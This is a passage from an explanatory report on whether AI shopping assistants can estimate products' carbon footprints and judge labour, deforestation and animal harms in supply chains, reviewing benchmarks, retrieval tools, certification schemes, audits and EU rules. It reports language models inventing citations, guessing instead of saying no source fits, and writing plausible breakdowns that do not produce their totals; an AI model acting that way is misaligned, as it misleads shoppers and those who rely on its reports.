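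| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1 | 0.821 | 0.64 | 0.953 |

The correlations for electronics are very high, but the category ranges from a computer mouse at about 4 kilograms to a monitor at 541, so anyone who knows that monitors are bigger than mice can get most of the order right. Garment footprints are closer together, and the correlation for o3-mini drops to 0.51. If footprints follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, o3-mini would order about two out of three random pairs of garments correctly, compared with one in two by chance.

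NDCG, a ranking score from search engine research, gives the most weight to the top of a list. Spillo and colleagues put the highest emitters at the top, so a high NDCG mainly shows that a model can identify the worst products. It is weaker evidence that the model can identify the lowest emitters, which a shopper looking for the greenest shirt needs.

The average error for clothing, 7.6 kilograms, is much smaller than the 102.9 for home and kitchen goods, but it exceeds the official footprints of the two T-shirts that Spillo and colleagues list, which are 4.51 and 5.70 kilograms. They also report that o3-mini's average error stayed below 6 kilograms for low-footprint products in every category, and they describe this as high precision, though an error of 6 kilograms would be more than 100% of either T-shirt's footprint.

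One product, however, makes the home and kitchen average look worse than it should. A line of toilet paper has an official footprint of 2,040 kilograms, which cannot be for a pack and is probably for a tonne of paper. The models guessed 1,075 and 3,861 kilograms, and this item accounts for about a fifth of o3-mini's average error in the category and more than a quarter of Gemini's.

*PCFBench*, published in August 2026 by Krishna Rao and colleagues, is a newer test that used stronger models. It covers eight frontier models from four developers, and the best came within a factor of two of the declared total for 77% of products. According to Trellis' *Why AI carbon footprinting tools are prone to misleading results*, the test included 175 products from materials, chemicals, textiles and other sectors, and the researchers work at Watershed, which sells its own footprinting tool. An estimate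 within a factor of two is accurate enough to tell a laptop from a T-shirt, since the laptops in *Eco-Amazon* have around 50 times the footprint of the T-shirts.

### Telling two laptops apart

Shoppers have usually decided what kind of product to buy before they choose a specific one, so the useful comparisons are between similar products. For these comparisons, the individual results that Spillo and colleagues publish are more informative than the averages.

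| Product | Official footprint (kg CO2e) | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo Chromebook C330 | 263 | 203.75 | 178.90 |
| Lenovo ThinkPad P1 Gen 5 | 312 | 347.50 | 639.25 |
| Dell U2717D monitor | 541 | 232.50 | 239.32 |
| Long-sleeve T-shirt | 4.51 | 6.60 | 6.05 |
| T-shirt | 5.70 | 5.32 | 5.55 |
| Levi's 501 jeans | 33.40 | 33.40 | 33.00 |

Both models put the Dell monitor below the ThinkPad, although its official footprint is 73% higher. Their estimates for the monitor are within 7 kilograms of each other, so they probably reflect a similar figure for a typical monitor. Model error may not fully explain the mismatch with the official figures. Zhang and colleagues found that reported footprints differ considerably between electronics companies because their boundaries and other assumptions differ, and Dell may have assumed that people leave their monitors on for longer.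 But an assistant that repeated the models' ranking would contradict the only official figures available.

The two Lenovo laptops make a fairer comparison because Lenovo declared both footprints. o3-mini and Gemini both correctly rank the Chromebook as greener, but they overestimate the difference. The official figure is 49 kilograms, almost exactly the saving in the earlier laptop example, while o3-mini's estimates put it at 144 kilograms and Gemini's at 460. A student who paid extra for the Chromebook because of Gemini's estimates would get about a ninth of the saving they expected.

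Both models rank the T-shirts in the wrong order. They estimate a larger footprint for the long-sleeve shirt, presumably because it uses more fabric, but its official footprint is smaller. A factor that a short description leaves out, such as the mill's source of electricity, can easily affect the footprint more than the extra fabric does.

The estimate for the jeans has the opposite problem. o3-mini gave exactly 33.40 kilograms, which is hardly credible as a calculation from a product description, and it had probably memorised the official figure. Spillo and colleagues accept that this may have happened but argue that it does no harm, because the aim is to get the right number, whether the model remembers it or infers it. That is fair for anyone buying those jeans, but every product in the test had an official declaration that a model might have seen in training, and most products on sale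 have none. The scores therefore probably overstate how well the same models would do on a pair of jeans without a declaration.

Results from a much weaker model suggest that, without that kind of knowledge, a model may estimate footprints poorly. *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (Vestrum, Bergh and Syrdal, 2026) tested a model with 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on 771 consumer-scale products from a public catalogue of footprints. When the model was given only a product's name, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.06 with the true figures, which is close to random. The correlation rose to 0.52 when the researchers added the five most similar products in the catalogue and their footprints. A plain average of those five footprints, with no language model making the estimate, reached 0.73.

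The average estimated the amount less accurately, with a median error of 123 kilograms, compared with 59 for the model that saw the five examples, so Vestrum and colleagues chose the model for their shopping experiment. The plain average would have been the better choice for an assistant that only has to say which of two products is greener.

Zhang and colleagues got much better results by limiting themselves to electronics. Their program describes each device by up to 40 features, including processor generation, memory, storage, battery and screen. It then averages the footprints of the most similar devices, giving more weight to those with more complete data. On Asus products that were not in the program's data, the average error was 11% for laptops and 20% for displays. It was about 17% for Dell products after the researchers adjusted for the difference between the two companies' figures.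 The approach works because laptops from different brands contain many of the same chips, and chips cause a large share of the emissions.

Even an 11% error may be too large for choosing between two similar laptops. For the two Lenovo machines, it would mean typical errors of about 29 and 35 kilograms. If these errors were independent, the typical error in the difference would be about 45 kilograms, nearly as large as the 49-kilogram difference. Errors that affect both estimates in the same way would cancel out, so the program might do better, but the test didn't measure whether it does.

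Averaging also has a limitation, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It estimates what devices with similar features usually emit, so a laptop made with wind power gets the same estimate as a similar one made with coal. If assistants ranked laptops this way, a company could halve its emissions without moving up the list, but would move up if it removed some memory.

How long the owner keeps the laptop may matter more than which one they buy. Manufacturing causes between 50% and 82% of lifetime emissions across types of electronic device, according to studies that Zhang and colleagues cite. For example, a laptop that causes 225 kilograms of emissions in manufacturing and 25 kilograms in each year of use would average 100 kilograms a year if its owner replaced it after three years, and 62.5 if they kept it for six. Keeping it for six years would save 37.5 kilograms a year, while choosing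 the Chromebook over the ThinkPad saves about 16 a year over three years. An assistant can recommend a laptop with a replaceable battery, which can help it last longer, even if it doesn't know either machine's footprint to the nearest 50 kilograms.

### Showing the working

A shopper who doubts a footprint estimate may ask the assistant to explain it. Donaldson and colleagues tested whether such explanations are reliable. They gave 22 life cycle assessment (LCA) tasks to 11 general-purpose models. Seventeen practitioners who reported at least five years' experience contributed 168 reviews of the answers, without knowing which model had written which.

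The reviewers judged that 37% of the answers contained inaccurate or misleading information. The rate was 25% for the three best models and 62.5% for the worst, DeepSeek-R1, but the survey ran that model's reasoning and final answer together, which confused the reviewers. They marked an answer down for even a single flaw. On a scale where 3 meant "good", no model averaged 3 for scientific accuracy.

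When tasks asked for citations, some models invented up to 40% of theirs. The reviewers found no invented citations from the Claude, Mistral, Nova and OpenAI models, but they checked so few that the true rate could be close to 10%.

The study is small, and most answers had only one reviewer, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed. It is also dated, since its models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are from early 2025 or before. The models could not search the web during the study, and an assistant that opens a source before citing it has much less need to make one up.

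*PCFBench* is a better guide to current models, and it shows that the difficulty remains. When the models estimated each footprint in steps, by breaking the product into materials and estimating the emissions of each, the share of results within a factor of two fell from 77% for the strongest models to between 37% and 58%. Only 45% to 75% of the breakdowns obeyed conservation of mass, which requires the materials' weights to be consistent with the product's weight.

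The totals are more accurate than the steps that are supposed to produce them, most likely because the models give a typical emissions figure for that kind of product instead of calculating one. This matters little to a shopper who only wants the total. But a shopper who asks how much a smaller screen would reduce emissions needs an accurate figure for the screen, and a breakdown written to accompany a typical total could badly mislead them while looking careful.

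### Looking up emission factors

The main remedy is retrieval, which means having the model look numbers up. *Mapping the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence in Life Cycle Assessment* (Mensikova, Rizzo and Hinkelman, 2026) analysed 538 papers on the subject and found a marked shift towards language models. Different tools automate different parts of an assessment. *SpiderGen*, for instance, drafts the map of processes that the assessment should cover.

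Balaji, Ebrahimi and colleagues, in *Emission Factor Recommendation for Life Cycle Assessments with Generative AI*, describe a system called Parakeet, which the researchers, most of them at Amazon, built to find emission factors. It works in three steps:

1. A language model rewrites the product's description in plain words. A line in an invoice that begins "FAC.WRC" becomes a combination wrench for use in warehouses.
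2. A second model turns the description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten database entries whose numbers are most similar.
3. The language model picks the best of the ten, or reports that none fits, and explains its choice.

The rewriting and the final check matter because similarity of meaning alone can go wrong. A search for "macbook" brings up the fruit.

Parakeet uses two kinds of emission factor. Spending-based factors give the average emissions per dollar for a whole industry. A US government model assigns fruit and nut farming 0.5 kilograms of CO2e per dollar, so the estimate for a $2 pear is 1 kilogram. Process-based factors come from studies of a particular product. One database gives 0.31 kilograms of CO2e per kilogram of pears grown in China, so the estimate for a 200-gram pear is about 0.06 kilograms, one-sixteenth of the spending-based figure.

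Spending-based factors cover everything people buy, but they are nearly useless for choosing between versions of the same product. They assign a 4-dollar pear twice the emissions of a 2-dollar pear, even if the more expensive pear costs more because the farmer used less fertiliser. An assistant that relied on them would always recommend the cheapest T-shirt as the greenest.

Parakeet's first choice of spending-based factor was right 82% to 97% of the time on four sets of business purchases. With process-based factors, it was right for 82% of grocery packaging and 71% of recipe ingredients. In about 93% of its mistakes on ingredients, the database had no suitable entry and Parakeet chose an unsuitable one. For example, it used grapes for wine, which leaves out the fermentation and the bottle. When the database had a suitable entry, Parakeet chose it 98% of the time.

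But the database had a suitable entry for only 354 of the 1,956 ingredients. The standard was strict, since an entry for carrots didn't count for carrot juice. A human analyst would have added the emissions from juicing to those from growing the carrots, but Parakeet cannot combine entries this way. Even so, gaps in the database limit what an assistant can look up more than search quality does, and a better language model won't fill them.

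The test may also overstate Parakeet's accuracy, because the people who decided on the right answers chose them from Parakeet's own shortlist. Matching by hand is not very reliable either. One of the researchers, who was new to the field, matched 55 items by hand in about four hours and disagreed with 40% of the choices he later rechecked. Parakeet took 17 seconds and cost 4 cents for each process-based factor, using a model several generations old.

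Matching is harder for the parts inside a product, because manufacturers often describe them in codes. *Entity Linking using LLMs for Automated Product Carbon Footprint Estimation* (Castle, Moreno Schneider and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on 21 industrial components. The system's first choice was right for 5 of them when it had technical datasheets to consult, while a person without expertise got 4 right. The sample is too small to show which is better, but neither was accurate enough to rely on for a laptop's parts list.

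Zhang and colleagues have the most complete system for electronics. It needs only a product's name. One AI agent decides which components to include in the assessment, while another searches for specifications and for photographs of the device's insides, which American regulators publish and repair enthusiasts post online. Image-recognition software then identifies and measures the chips. The system's estimates of manufacturing emissions for iPhones differed from Apple's own figures by 18% on average, and it collected the data in under a minute. A shopping assistant could plausibly use a tool like this today, at least for products that someone has taken apart.

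### Giving an honest range

An estimate that may be off by half is still useful if the shopper knows how far off it may be. Yet Spillo and colleagues' prompt required a single number for each product, and a figure like 639.25 kilograms is more precise than the method justifies. Donaldson and colleagues cite an argument that ordinary training makes this problem worse, because a model tends to score higher in tests by guessing than by answering "I don't know". Parakeet seems to guess in this way when it chooses grapes for wine, despite instructions to report when nothing fits.

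Averaging similar products also provides a range with little extra work. If the most similar laptops have footprints between 220 and 340 kilograms, the new one probably does too. Zhang and colleagues calculated 95% ranges this way, and every figure that the company had reported for the test products fell inside them. Such ranges should miss about one time in 20, so these may have been slightly too wide, which is better than too narrow. Like the averages, the ranges can be wrong for unusual products, and a laptop from an unusually clean factory could fall well below its range.

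For other products, the *PCFBench* result suggests that an assistant using one of the strongest models could, as a rough rule, give a range from half to double its estimate and expect the official total to fall within it about three times out of four. An estimate of 300 kilograms for a laptop would become "probably between 150 and 600 kilograms". Many users would find this unhelpful, but it would stop them from paying for a difference of 49 kilograms.

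Two laptops' estimated footprint ranges can overlap almost entirely even when one laptop clearly has the smaller footprint. If both have the same processor and come from the same factory, but one has a smaller screen and less memory, its footprint is almost certainly lower, and an assistant can say so without giving a figure. But on present evidence, an assistant can't compare two unrelated brands of T-shirt from their descriptions and be right much more often than not.

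### The emissions of asking

Answering the question also takes electricity. *Toward Sustainable AI Deployment* (2026) estimates 900 grams of CO2e per million tokens of output for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 70 grams for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, give or take 50%. A token is a word or part of a word, so a 500-token answer would cause about 0.45 grams with Sonnet or 0.035 grams with Haiku. These figures leave out the energy used to read the question. Google's 2025 figure for a typical text prompt to Gemini was 0.03 grams.

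At 0.45 grams per answer, it takes about 700,000 answers to match the ThinkPad's footprint and more than 12,000 to match a T-shirt's. If the whole 49-kilogram difference between the ThinkPad and the Chromebook were a real saving, an answer with a 1 in 100,000 chance of moving a buyer to the Chromebook would, on average, roughly offset its own emissions.

A thorough estimate takes more computing. Suppose an assistant looked up 100 laptop components the way Parakeet does, reading about 11,000 tokens and writing about 500 for each. If reading a token took as much energy as writing one, a pessimistic assumption, the whole search would emit about 1 kilogram of CO2e with the larger Claude model. That is small compared with a laptop's footprint, but repeating the search for each of a million students would be wasteful when the developer could do it once and store the result.

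## Tracing labour, land and animal harms through supply chains

An assistant can estimate a laptop's emissions from its specification, because they depend largely on the chips, screen and battery. But a product doesn't show how the factory treated its workers. Two black T-shirts can have the same weight, fabric and price even though one factory pays for overtime and the other makes its staff work 70 hours a week. A description of coffee beans doesn't reveal whether the farmer cleared forest to grow them, and a chicken breast looks much the same whether or not the bird ever went outdoors.

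To tell such products apart, an assistant needs traceability, the ability to follow a product or its materials back to the farms and factories they came from. A T-shirt needs at least two trails, one for the cotton and one for the companies that spun, dyed and sewed it, because a certificate for the cotton farm doesn't cover the treatment of the workers who sewed the shirt.

### Four chain-of-custody models

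A material's chain of custody is the sequence of companies that own or control it on its way to the shop. ISEAL's *Chain of custody models and definitions* (2016), a guide for organisations that set sustainability standards, describes the main ways of linking a certified farm to a claim on a finished product. The table lists them from the strongest link to the weakest.

| Model | What happens to the cotton | What a seller can truthfully say about the shirt |
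|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Cotton from one certified farm stays apart from all other cotton | The cotton came from this farm |
| Segregated | Cotton from certified farms mixes only with other certified cotton | All the cotton came from certified farms, possibly in a named country |
| Mass balance | Certified and ordinary cotton can mix, but nobody can sell more as certified than they bought | Usually nothing about this shirt, only that the company bought a matching amount of certified cotton |
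| Book and claim | Certificates are on sale separately from the cotton | Nothing about this shirt, only that someone paid for a certificate |

Suppose a mill that uses mass balance buys 20 tonnes of certified cotton and 40 tonnes of ordinary cotton. Ignoring waste, it can sell any 20 tonnes of its yarn as certified, so a shirt made from that yarn may contain no certified cotton. The mill may have up to a year to balance its certified sales against its certified purchases.

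The exception is batch-level mass balance, in which the mill records how much certified cotton goes into each batch. If a third of a batch is certified, the company can label every shirt as containing 33% certified cotton, or it can label a third of the shirts as certified and leave the rest unlabelled, even though all the shirts are physically identical.

This can be legitimate. If paying for a certified tonne leads a farmer to grow one more, the land benefits equally whoever ends up wearing the cotton. Book and claim can work just as well, though Accountability Framework's *Credit trading / Certificate trading / Book and claim* (2024) defines it as having no link to the physical flow of materials. But shoppers who want no part in forced labour and customs officers enforcing an import ban care about the cotton in the actual shirt.

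Old web pages could mislead an assistant about Better Cotton, a large cotton scheme, because its rules have changed. Better Cotton (2023) forbade its members to suggest that its cotton was physically traceable to end products, even if they had their own tracing systems. The scheme has since introduced physical tracing and set May 2026 as the deadline for phasing out its mass-balance label. Under the Better Cotton Initiative's *Claims Framework* (2025), a shirt can carry the new consumer label only if all its cotton, apart from small trims, physically came from certified farms and that cotton makes up at least 30% of the shirt's weight, so the rest can be polyester.

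### From the field to the shop

American cotton is well documented as far as the spinning mill. According to CottonWorks' *U.S. Cotton Traceability*, an industry guide, farmers pack the harvest into large numbered modules, some with radio tags. The gin, which separates the fibre from the seeds, logs each module's number and puts a tag with a twelve-digit number on every bale. The tag stays on through government quality testing, storage and shipping, until a spinning mill opens the bale.

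The record of which farm grew a garment's cotton usually ends at the spinning mill. Mills blend fibre from several bales because, as Oregon Tilth explains, this makes the fibre more uniform and speeds up spinning. A careful mill can note which bales went into which yarn, but this yields a list of farms, which must then be passed along through knitting, dyeing, cutting and sewing, often at different companies in different countries. According to IISD's *From Cotton Ginner to Retail Rack*, much of the information about where and how a garment was produced is lost by the time it reaches the shop.

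Many materials are mixed earlier in the supply chain, which hides where they came from. texfash's *Fibre Traceability Systems Cannot Meet New Regulatory Evidence Standards, New Paper Argues* reports that traders pool raw cotton by grade and moisture, and that after ginning, the cotton can't be linked to the field where it grew. Buyers mix wool from different farms by fibre thickness, and tanneries permanently merge hides. Fresh eggs are an exception because they stay whole. In the EU, a code on the shell shows the farming method, country and farm, but it doesn't help people buying products made from eggs, such as mayonnaise.

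The country on a garment's label is a poor guide to where its cotton grew. The best-studied case is Xinjiang, a region of western China where researchers and governments have documented forced labour of Uyghurs and other minorities. *Disentangling the Knot* (2022) estimates that American imports containing Xinjiang cotton fell as buyers moved away from China. But many other countries buy Chinese yarn and fabric, so shirts sewn there can still contain Xinjiang cotton.

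Tracing is growing from a low base. Better Cotton reported in 2025 that brands had bought just over 306,000 kilograms of its physically traced cotton since 2023, enough for about 1.5 million T-shirts at 200 grams each. Textalks' *Better Cotton shifts from mass balance to traceability as compliance pressures rise* reports that in the same year Better Cotton called more than half of its cotton entering supply chains traceable. That share would be far more than 306,000 kilograms, so it probably includes cotton that starts out with a record but doesn't reach a brand with it intact.

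### How much an audit is worth

Knowing which factory made a shirt helps only if someone also knows the working conditions there. Most of that information comes from social audits, in which an inspector checks a factory's pay, working hours and safety.

Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour relations expert at Cornell University, studied more than 40,000 audits and found that about 45% relied on false or unreliable information. In China and India, more than half of 31,652 audits over seven years did, according to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. Because the errors mostly make factories look better than they are, they don't average out.

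A made-up example shows how much this weakens a pass as evidence. Suppose 40 out of 100 factories break the law on working hours. A reliable audit always catches them, and an unreliable one never does. If 45% of audits are unreliable, 18 of the 40 offenders pass, along with all 60 of the others. A pass should then lower a shopper's estimate of the chance that a factory breaks the law from 40% to about 23% (18 out of 78). But offenders have more reason to falsify their records. If 75% of their audits are unreliable, 30 of them pass, and the estimate only falls to 33%. A failed audit is much stronger evidence, since few factories would fake a bad result.

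AsiaGlobal Online points out that factories often pay their own auditors, and that auditors have little power to investigate suspected lies and seldom face legal consequences for wrong reports. Human Rights Watch found similar conflicts of interest in both audits and certification, and judged both inadequate for ensuring respect for human rights.

### Testing the cotton itself

Physical tests can help trace where cotton was grown without relying on paperwork. The oxygen, hydrogen and carbon in cotton each have heavier and lighter forms, called isotopes, whose ratios vary with the conditions where the plant grew. A laboratory measures these ratios, along with traces of other elements, and compares them with those in samples from known places.

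US customs officers use isotope tests to look for Xinjiang cotton. In May 2023, 10 of 37 garments (27%) had results consistent with it, according to Just Style's *Isotopic testing shows ten of 37 garments contain Xinjiang cotton*. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported 13 positives among 86 items across three batches since 2022, so the other two batches had 3 among 49, or about 6%. Customs officials didn't tell Reuters how they had chosen the garments, but they say they concentrate on the highest-risk goods, so the May rate is probably higher than the rate for American clothing in general.

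A larger commercial study found Xinjiang cotton in 19% of 822 products between February 2023 and March 2024, according to Schenkman, in *Cotton traced to Xinjiang, China, present in over 800 products*. That is about 156 products, not the more than 800 in the headline. Among the positive samples whose sellers claimed a single origin, 57% were labelled as entirely American cotton. Two-thirds of all positive samples were blends with cotton from elsewhere, Fashion Dive reports. The two companies behind the study sell tracing or testing services, so they benefit from an alarming result, but the finding is in the same range as the customs figures.

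The tests' error rate is harder to establish. Cotton Incorporated's *Considerations When Evaluating Traceability Solutions* (2025) advises companies to ask how well a laboratory's reference samples cover the world's cotton regions, and whether blending and processing affect the result. It also warns that the tests are slow and expensive. *Provenancing Archaeological Wool Textiles from Medieval Northern Europe* gives accuracy figures for a similar method, in which isotopes placed 77% of textile samples in the right region and 66% in the right settlement. Medieval wool is a poor proxy for modern cotton, but the study shows that an isotope match gives only a probable origin.

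Another option is to spray synthetic DNA or another marker onto the cotton and test for it later. Finding the marker shows that a shirt contains some of the marked cotton, but not necessarily how much, so it is better evidence that the shirt contains a farm's cotton than that it contains no other cotton. Neither kind of test shows whether a farm or factory treats its workers well.

### Social life cycle assessment

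When nobody has traced a product's supply chain, analysts can use averages instead. Social life cycle assessment tries to estimate a product's effects on people, much as an ordinary life cycle assessment estimates its emissions. *Evaluating the landscape of social assessment methods* (Van Dulmen, Blanco Rocha and colleagues, 2025) applied five methods to a T-shirt made with cotton and yarn from India, sewn in Bangladesh and sold to a buyer in Germany.

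Two of the methods use a database of social risks by country and industry. One counts the hours of work behind a product and weights them by risk. The database puts Indian textile production at 0.25 hours of work per dollar of output, so 4 dollars' worth of yarn takes one hour. If the risk of some problem is low, that hour counts as 0.1 "medium risk hours". Van Dulmen and colleagues say that such totals can't be interpreted on their own. The totals also rise with price, so unless an analyst corrects the default figures, a mill that charges more because it pays better wages gets a worse score.

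The second database method averages conditions along the whole chain. Its results showed a very high risk to indigenous people's rights, but couldn't show which stage of production the risk came from.

The other three methods assess the actual companies, using their policies, interviews and questionnaires. The results can be quite different from the averages. Forced labour is a recognised risk in the Bangladeshi clothing industry, but the researchers concluded that this factory, which had strong policies against it, did not use it. They did say that its working weeks of more than 60 hours needed urgent action. For the Indian yarn supplier, they couldn't get enough information to complete two of the three assessments, even though they were in contact with the companies. An assistant with a web browser is unlikely to find out more about suppliers beyond the sewing factory.

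These scores leave out animals. A social assessment of a chicken dinner, for example, covers the slaughterhouse workers but not the chickens. In *Towards a non-speciesist social life cycle assessment*, Mann, Richter and colleagues (2025) object to this omission and propose ways to include animals.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's deforestation regulation will require importers to have the coordinates of the land where a crop grew and to show that nobody cleared forest there after 2020. After two postponements, it is due to apply to large and medium-sized companies from 30 December 2026 and to most smaller ones from 30 June 2027, according to *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test* (Mercer, 2026). The law covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, so it applies to the beef in a recipe but not to a cotton T-shirt. It also doesn't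 cover imported chicken, even if the birds ate soya from cleared land.

American and European rules on forced labour differ in who must prove it. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act presumes that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer can prove otherwise, as Ecotextile News explains. The EU's 2024 regulation, which is set to apply from December 2027, bans products made with forced labour anywhere in the world, but generally requires the authorities to prove that forced labour took place.

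Digital product passports are electronic records that a buyer can open by scanning a code on the product. The EU's 2024 ecodesign regulation provides for them but leaves the details to separate rules for each product type. The Commission's 2025 work plan scheduled the clothing rules for 2027, and companies will have time to adapt after that, so an assistant can't yet expect a T-shirt to have a passport. The regulation is mainly about durability, repair, recycling and environmental impact, so a shirt's passport may contain much more information about its fabric than about the pay of the person who sewed it.

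An EU directive on green claims has applied since 27 September 2026. It bans vague environmental claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the seller can show recognised excellent environmental performance, and it bans claims that offsets make a product carbon neutral. Sustainability labels, including those about social conditions, must come from a certification scheme or a public authority. Enforcement depends on national laws, and Bluesign's *EmpCo* (2026) notes that some countries missed the March deadline to pass them.

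The directive treats environmental and social claims differently. Only the general rules against misleading consumers apply to "ethically made" without a label, because it isn't a vague environmental claim. The same rules plausibly apply to what a shop's own chatbot tells customers, because the chatbot is part of how the shop sells.

### Which records an assistant can read

Much of the best evidence is out of an assistant's reach.

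| Record | Who can usually see it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Product page | Anyone | What the seller claims |
| Better Cotton label | Anyone | That the shirt's cotton is certified |
| Brand's list of suppliers | Anyone, if the brand publishes one | Which factories may have made the shirt |
| Audit report | The factory, the auditor and their clients | Conditions on the day, if the records are honest |
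| American bale number | Cotton merchants and mills | Where a bale came from |
| Deforestation statement | Companies in the supply chain and the authorities | Where a crop such as coffee grew |
| Isotope test | Whoever ordered it | The region where the cotton probably grew |

Even public records are less specific than they look. The number on a Better Cotton label identifies the brand, not the batch of cotton, so two shirts from the same brand carry the same number. An assistant can check whether a brand is on the scheme's public member list, but it can't see the trading records, which are open only to registered companies. Customs test results were secret until Reuters obtained them through a freedom of information request.

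When an assistant can't see a product's records, it can sometimes rely on a law instead. Once the deforestation rules apply, coffee that a large importer legally brings into the EU should have passed a check, even if the shopper never sees the coordinates. This is weaker evidence than the record, because some companies will break the law. Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) had already reported in October that palm oil giants risked violations.

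### What language models have done with the evidence

In the most direct test, *Towards AI-augmented sustainability assessments* (Cole and colleagues, 2025) had human assessors and a system based on language models judge the same carton product in Finland against the same social criteria, such as labour practices and human rights. The two agreed on 50% of the outcomes. How good that is depends on the number of possible grades. For example, two assessors choosing at random from five equally likely grades would agree 20% of the time.

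Cole and colleagues found that when the model and human assessors disagreed, the model was fairer in some cases and the humans understood the context better in others. They traced the disagreements to three causes. The humans used background knowledge that the model didn't have, and they gave bad news more weight than good news. On some topics, the model's and the humans' assessments favoured different groups, such as workers or the local community.

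People may be right to give bad news more weight than good when companies write most of the good news themselves. A company can easily publish a page about its commitment to fair pay, whereas a report of unpaid wages usually means that someone investigated. If a model counts the two equally, a company with good public relations can sway its assessment. Cole and colleagues suggest giving the model more background material and spelling out such judgements in its instructions.

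Another approach is to restrict the model's sources. *FITS* (2025) describes a prototype that extracts and sorts information about fashion brands from sources such as reports by non-governmental organisations, because general-purpose models tend to give fabricated answers on this subject. This partly addresses the public relations problem, but the prototype's answers are about brands, each of which may buy from hundreds of factories.

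Altammami (2025), in *Intelligent Support for Sustainability Awareness in Online Shopping*, extracted hints about health, environment, society and economy from the product descriptions that shoppers see and compared them with experts' ratings of the products. She used the pattern of mismatches to shape the instructions for a language model, which wrote a short message for shoppers. Reviewers and users generally found the messages clear, relevant and helpful. The design is useful because it treats the gap between the description and the experts' view as information. But a clear message can still be false, and neither a description nor an expert's rating of a type of product identifies the factory that made a particular shirt.

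### Believing the seller and blaming the region

An assistant can make a claim that the seller can't support by changing the seller's wording in small steps. A brand writes that it "supports certified cotton", meaning that it buys some through mass balance. An assistant shortens this to "made with certified cotton", and then, in a list of recommendations, to "ethically made". That last phrase implies that the people who sewed the garment were treated well, which the cotton certificate doesn't cover.

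The other mistake is to accuse a company because of where it operates. An assistant that knew only the average for Bangladesh might have linked the factory in the T-shirt study to forced labour, which the researchers say would have been wrong. If one in ten factories in a region uses forced labour, an assistant that accuses all of them will be wrong nine times out of ten. It can truthfully say that one in ten does and that it doesn't know whether a particular factory is one of them.

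It is hard to avoid these mistakes at the same time, because much of the evidence that clears a company comes from the company itself. The research that cleared the Bangladeshi factory relied heavily on the factory's policies and its own answers. Of the Xinjiang-positive samples with a single claimed origin, 57% had American labels. The study doesn't report how many products with American labels tested negative, so this figure doesn't show what share of American labels are false.

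An average is more reliable as a guide to a single producer when producers are similar. Most supermarket chicken without a welfare label comes from fast-growing birds in large indoor sheds, so an assistant can describe the likely life of a particular bird with some confidence. Two sewing factories on the same street can treat their staff very differently, so an assistant can infer much less about either of them from the average.

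A developer who responds only to complaints will end up with an assistant that is too lenient towards sellers, because wrongly accused companies will complain and a mistreated seamstress won't.

Searching the web for scandals introduces a different bias. Journalists and campaigners investigate famous brands more than obscure ones, so a well-known company that publishes its supplier list can look worse than an anonymous seller with no record. An assistant that ranked shirts by the number of bad reports would recommend the anonymous seller.

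An assistant is safer separating what a label claims, what the evidence shows and what is unknown. For a shirt with the new Better Cotton label, it could say that the cotton comes from certified farms, that the brand doesn't name the factory, and that the assistant found no independent information about pay or hours there. If another shirt has the same label and the same gaps, the assistant has no grounds for ranking either higher for its treatment of workers.

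## How much weight assistants give to harms nobody mentions

An assistant can know that one laptop has a smaller environmental footprint than another and still ignore the difference when it picks one. Its default weight on a harm is how much its choices shift to avoid that harm when neither the user nor the system prompt mentions it. Suppose a tourist asks an assistant to book a traditional show. If the assistant books a bullfight as often as it would book an equally suitable show that hurts no animals, its default weight on the bulls' suffering is zero.

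When avoiding a harm costs money, researchers can express the weight an assistant gives that harm as an implied price, the extra cost divided by the harm avoided. An assistant that spends 10 euros more on a laptop to save 50 kilograms of CO2 has paid 200 euros a tonne. If it turns that laptop down, its implied price is probably below 200 euros a tonne. A single choice gives only an upper or lower limit, so to find the price itself, researchers have to vary the extra cost until the assistant switches.

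*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) compares carbon prices with two benchmarks. Germany's environment agency estimated that a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2024 does 300 euros of damage. In the EU's carbon market, permits to emit a tonne sold at auction for an average of 73.43 euros in 2025. Saving 100 kilograms is therefore worth 30 euros by the damage estimate and about 7 euros by the permit price. The permit price is a weaker measure of harm because it depends on how many permits the EU issues. The damage estimate would be higher if the agency hadn't discounted future people's losses by 1% a year.

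By either measure, saving 50 kilograms of emissions is worth at most 15 euros, so an assistant that recommended paying an extra 100 euros for a laptop on those grounds alone would be giving emissions too much weight. If two laptops are equally good and cost the same, though, even a tiny weight on emissions should decide between them.

### A weight that anyone can read

A shop's recommendation software can state its weight on emissions outright. Vestrum and colleagues used their footprint estimates to add one to three standard recommendation programs, which they had trained on Amazon reviews. For each shopper, a program picked the 100 products it rated most relevant, and the researchers reordered these by

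score = (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × footprint.

Relevance and footprint both run from 0 to 1. The weight on emissions, λ, runs from 0, where the footprint has no effect, to 1, where only the footprint counts. Suppose one monitor has a relevance of 0.9 and a footprint of 0.5, and another has a relevance of 0.8 and a footprint of 0.1. Both score 0.62 at λ = 0.2, and the second monitor ranks higher only when λ is above that.

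To see how much the reordering worsened the lists for shoppers, the researchers hid one product that each shopper had reviewed and checked how high the new list placed it. When they let this measure fall by up to 5%, two of the programs cut the average estimated footprint of the top ten products by roughly 70% to 86%. The third cut it by more than 80% for home and kitchen goods but by only 7.6% for electronics. Vestrum and colleagues think this is partly because the third program's relevance scores were further apart, so moving a greener product up the list reduced relevance more.

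These cuts are probably easier to achieve in a list than in what people buy. Replacing a monitor with a cable makes a list much greener, but the shopper may still need a monitor. A weight that greatly changes the whole list can also have little effect on the choice between two laptops. If the largest footprint in the catalogue were 10,000 kilograms, a difference of 50 kilograms would be 0.005 on the footprint scale, and at λ = 0.2 it would outweigh a relevance gap of at most about 0.001.

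A shop can publish λ, the weight it gives to diffuse harms, and a regulator can check it. A language model has no such setting, so researchers have to infer the weight from the model's choices.

### Flights, fruit baskets and batteries

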